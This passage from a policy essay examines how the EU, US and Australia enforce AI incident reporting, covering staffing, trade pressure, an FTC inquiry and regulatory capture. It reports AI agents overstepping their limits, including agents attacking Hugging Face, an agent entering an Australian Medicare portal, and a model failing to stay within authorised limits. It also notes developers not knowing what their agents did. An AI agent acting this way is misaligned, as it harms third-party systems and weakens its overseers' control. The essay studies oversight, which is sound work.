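An agency also needs people who can check what developers tell it. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Split among seven leading developers, that would be fewer than six people each, and about thirty other companies also have open requests. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people in July. Benifei says staffing is still far from enough for the risks.

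The EU also had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos, which took months to test after the United States issued export control orders. An EU official told AFP that the problem could recur. Article 92 obliges developers to give access, but a developer could not comply without breaking US law if the United States had forbidden it to export the model.

The United States has also put pressure on the EU over fines. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a separate law on digital markets. President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and said it would pay a very big price. An official who wants to fine an American AI developer must therefore expect trouble over trade, which gives the developer a reason to doubt that the fine will come. If the Commission holds back, outsiders could mistake fear of Washington for sympathy with the company.

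### The United States

American policy lacks most of the pyramid's middle steps. At the base is a White House accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Ayres and Braithwaite would place it at the bottom of their industry-wide pyramid, where an industry regulates itself. No court can enforce the accord, and there is no agreed next step if a signatory breaks its promises.

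State laws impose duties and small fines. The differences between these laws already matter for honesty with regulators, because a developer can comply fully with one state's law without telling that state about an incident that another authority learns of. California's reporting threshold allowed this in the Hugging Face case. New York's act has not yet taken effect and Illinois's audits have not begun, so there is no evidence from either. The proposed FRONTIER Act would add licensed private verifiers, whose value would depend on safeguards like those used in Gujarat.

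The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has taken a much tougher line. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating the whole industry. Infobae, citing Axios, reports that on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for information on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had announced no legal action against either company.

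The FTC opened its inquiry without first spending a year in friendly talks. The inquiry covers whether companies harmed or misled consumers, which is narrower than whether their models are safe. The FTC can go to court over deception, but it does not license models or inspect developers routinely. An investigation may uncover more than a conversation would, but it also gives each company's lawyers a reason to control what engineers write down and whom they speak to. Ayres and Braithwaite expect this reaction when an agency starts with suspicion.

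The investigation also includes METR, which both companies used to examine their incidents. The scrutiny could be a useful check, since critics dispute METR's independence. But if outside evaluators expect federal lawyers to read their notes, they may take fewer, and developers may be slower to give them access.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on the day the demand for testimony became known. It warned investors in the filing that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change the design of its models. Public companies owe investors accurate accounts of serious risks, so a stock market listing may bring out information that a safety regulator cannot get. But an incident report can also lower a listed company's share price within minutes, which widens the gap in the earlier calculation, where reporting already cost far more than silence.

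A federal task force created by Trump has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae, while California allows 15 days. Ars Technica observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had been slow to report some earlier incidents. Andrew Ferguson, who co-leads the task force, receives companies' reports while also chairing the FTC, which is investigating those companies. Aviation regulators had NASA collect pilots' reports to keep these two roles separate.

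At the other extreme, the federal government can hold a model back, as it did with the export control orders on Mythos. Such orders are severe, but they work poorly as the top of an enforcement pyramid. Export controls protect national security, so they depend on what a model can do and where it might go, rather than on the developer's conduct. A developer that has been honest about its incidents can still face an order, and a dishonest one with a weaker model probably won't.

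American law gives regulators few sanctions between small state fines and an export order for a developer that misreports an incident. No federal agency has intermediate sanctions for AI like those the NRC used on nuclear plants and the FAA used on Boeing. Without them, a regulator has to choose between a letter that a rich company can ignore and a lawsuit that may take years. Eight states chose to sue OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's alleged harm to minors.

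For now, companies have imposed some of the missing sanctions on themselves. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 30 November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic separately repeated their calls for stricter rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). These pauses were costly, so they are better evidence of good intentions than a signature on a code. But the companies decide when the pauses begin and end, and a rival that does not pause gains customers.

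Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A developer that had been counting on Congress to override the state laws may now expect to deal with state regulators for longer. In Scholz's terms, that would raise its discount factor and give it more reason to be honest with those regulators.

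### A Medicare portal in Australia

The Services Australia case shows how a developer may treat a government that has no regular dealings with it. The agent gained access through a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that Services Australia runs. OpenAI took between two and six and a half weeks to tell the government, depending on the day in August when it learned of the access. New York's 72-hour limit would have prohibited even a two-week delay, and California's 15-day limit would have allowed the delay only if OpenAI had learned of the access at the very end of August. Australia had no comparable reporting requirement and began to consider one afterwards.

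OpenAI briefed the European Commission, which it met regularly, before publishing its account of the Hugging Face attack, but took weeks to tell Australia, which it did not meet regularly, about access to a government system. This comparison cannot show whether regular contact made OpenAI quicker to report, because EU law also required reporting and fines were on the way, while Australia had neither a reporting duty nor fines. OpenAI may also have hurried in July because it feared exposure, since Hugging Face had already gone public.

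An Australian regulator would probably still have little contact with the large developers even if it had a reporting law. Like Canada in the earlier example, it would have little leverage on its own. Joining other countries in a common reporting system would let Australia share in a relationship that matters more to the developer.

### Ignorance and concealment

The enforcement game assumes that a developer knows what happened and chooses whether to report it, but even an honest developer cannot report its agents' actions if it does not know about them. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and it found the access to Services Australia at least a month after it happened.

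An agency that treats every late discovery as a lie will punish honest developers. In the earlier arithmetic, a 5 percent chance of being wrongly condemned almost doubled the share of lies that the agency had to catch. A 10 percent chance would nearly triple it, to 0.31. A developer with poorly monitored agents has less reason to be truthful about the incidents it does know of, because it expects to lose the agency's trust anyway.

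The Commission can avoid this problem under the AI Act because it can fine a developer for negligence as well as intent. It could penalise a company for failing to keep logs or monitor its agents without accusing anyone of lying, and treat leniently a company that kept good logs but found an incident late. The November questions about monitoring and changed practices would help it distinguish between these cases.

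The public record contains several signs of candour. OpenAI and Anthropic filed reports with the Commission, Anthropic told the American government about the visa forms, and both companies published accounts that embarrassed them. There were also delays, and the Commission first learned of some cases from newspapers. Nobody has publicly shown that either company deliberately hid an incident from a regulator. But a successfully hidden incident would not appear in this record, and the agencies have only begun to ask for the totals that would let them look for one.

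### Signs of capture

The AI Office has not so far behaved like a captured agency. It sent formal requests three weeks after its powers began, including to the companies it knew best. It judged their voluntary documents inadequate and went back with harder questions. A captured agency could have let the talks continue through the autumn, since the Commission had promised that they would.

Bernstein's theory also predicts that agencies will be zealous at this stage, so a captured agency would look different from an independent one only later, when a developer the staff have known for years files a doubtful report and no journalist is watching. The people involved have not yet had time to rotate, leave for a developer or get used to overlooking things.

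If the Commission never goes beyond requests for information, capture will be only one possible explanation. The Commission may also decide that the exemption for testing defeats its case, lack the staff for an evaluation, fear retaliation from Washington, or receive answers that satisfy it. Under Carpenter and Moss's proposed test, a critic would have to rule out these other explanations and show that the developers' influence changed the decision.

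Outsiders have little information about enforcement and few ways to complain. Regnier declined to describe what developers had supplied. The AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement in November, but the forum's members have no right to see the files. According to Help Net Security, the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A campaign group that suspects a frontier developer of hiding an incident also cannot use the channels for insiders and downstream companies. It can only write to the Commission, which may not reply, or persuade an insider to report.
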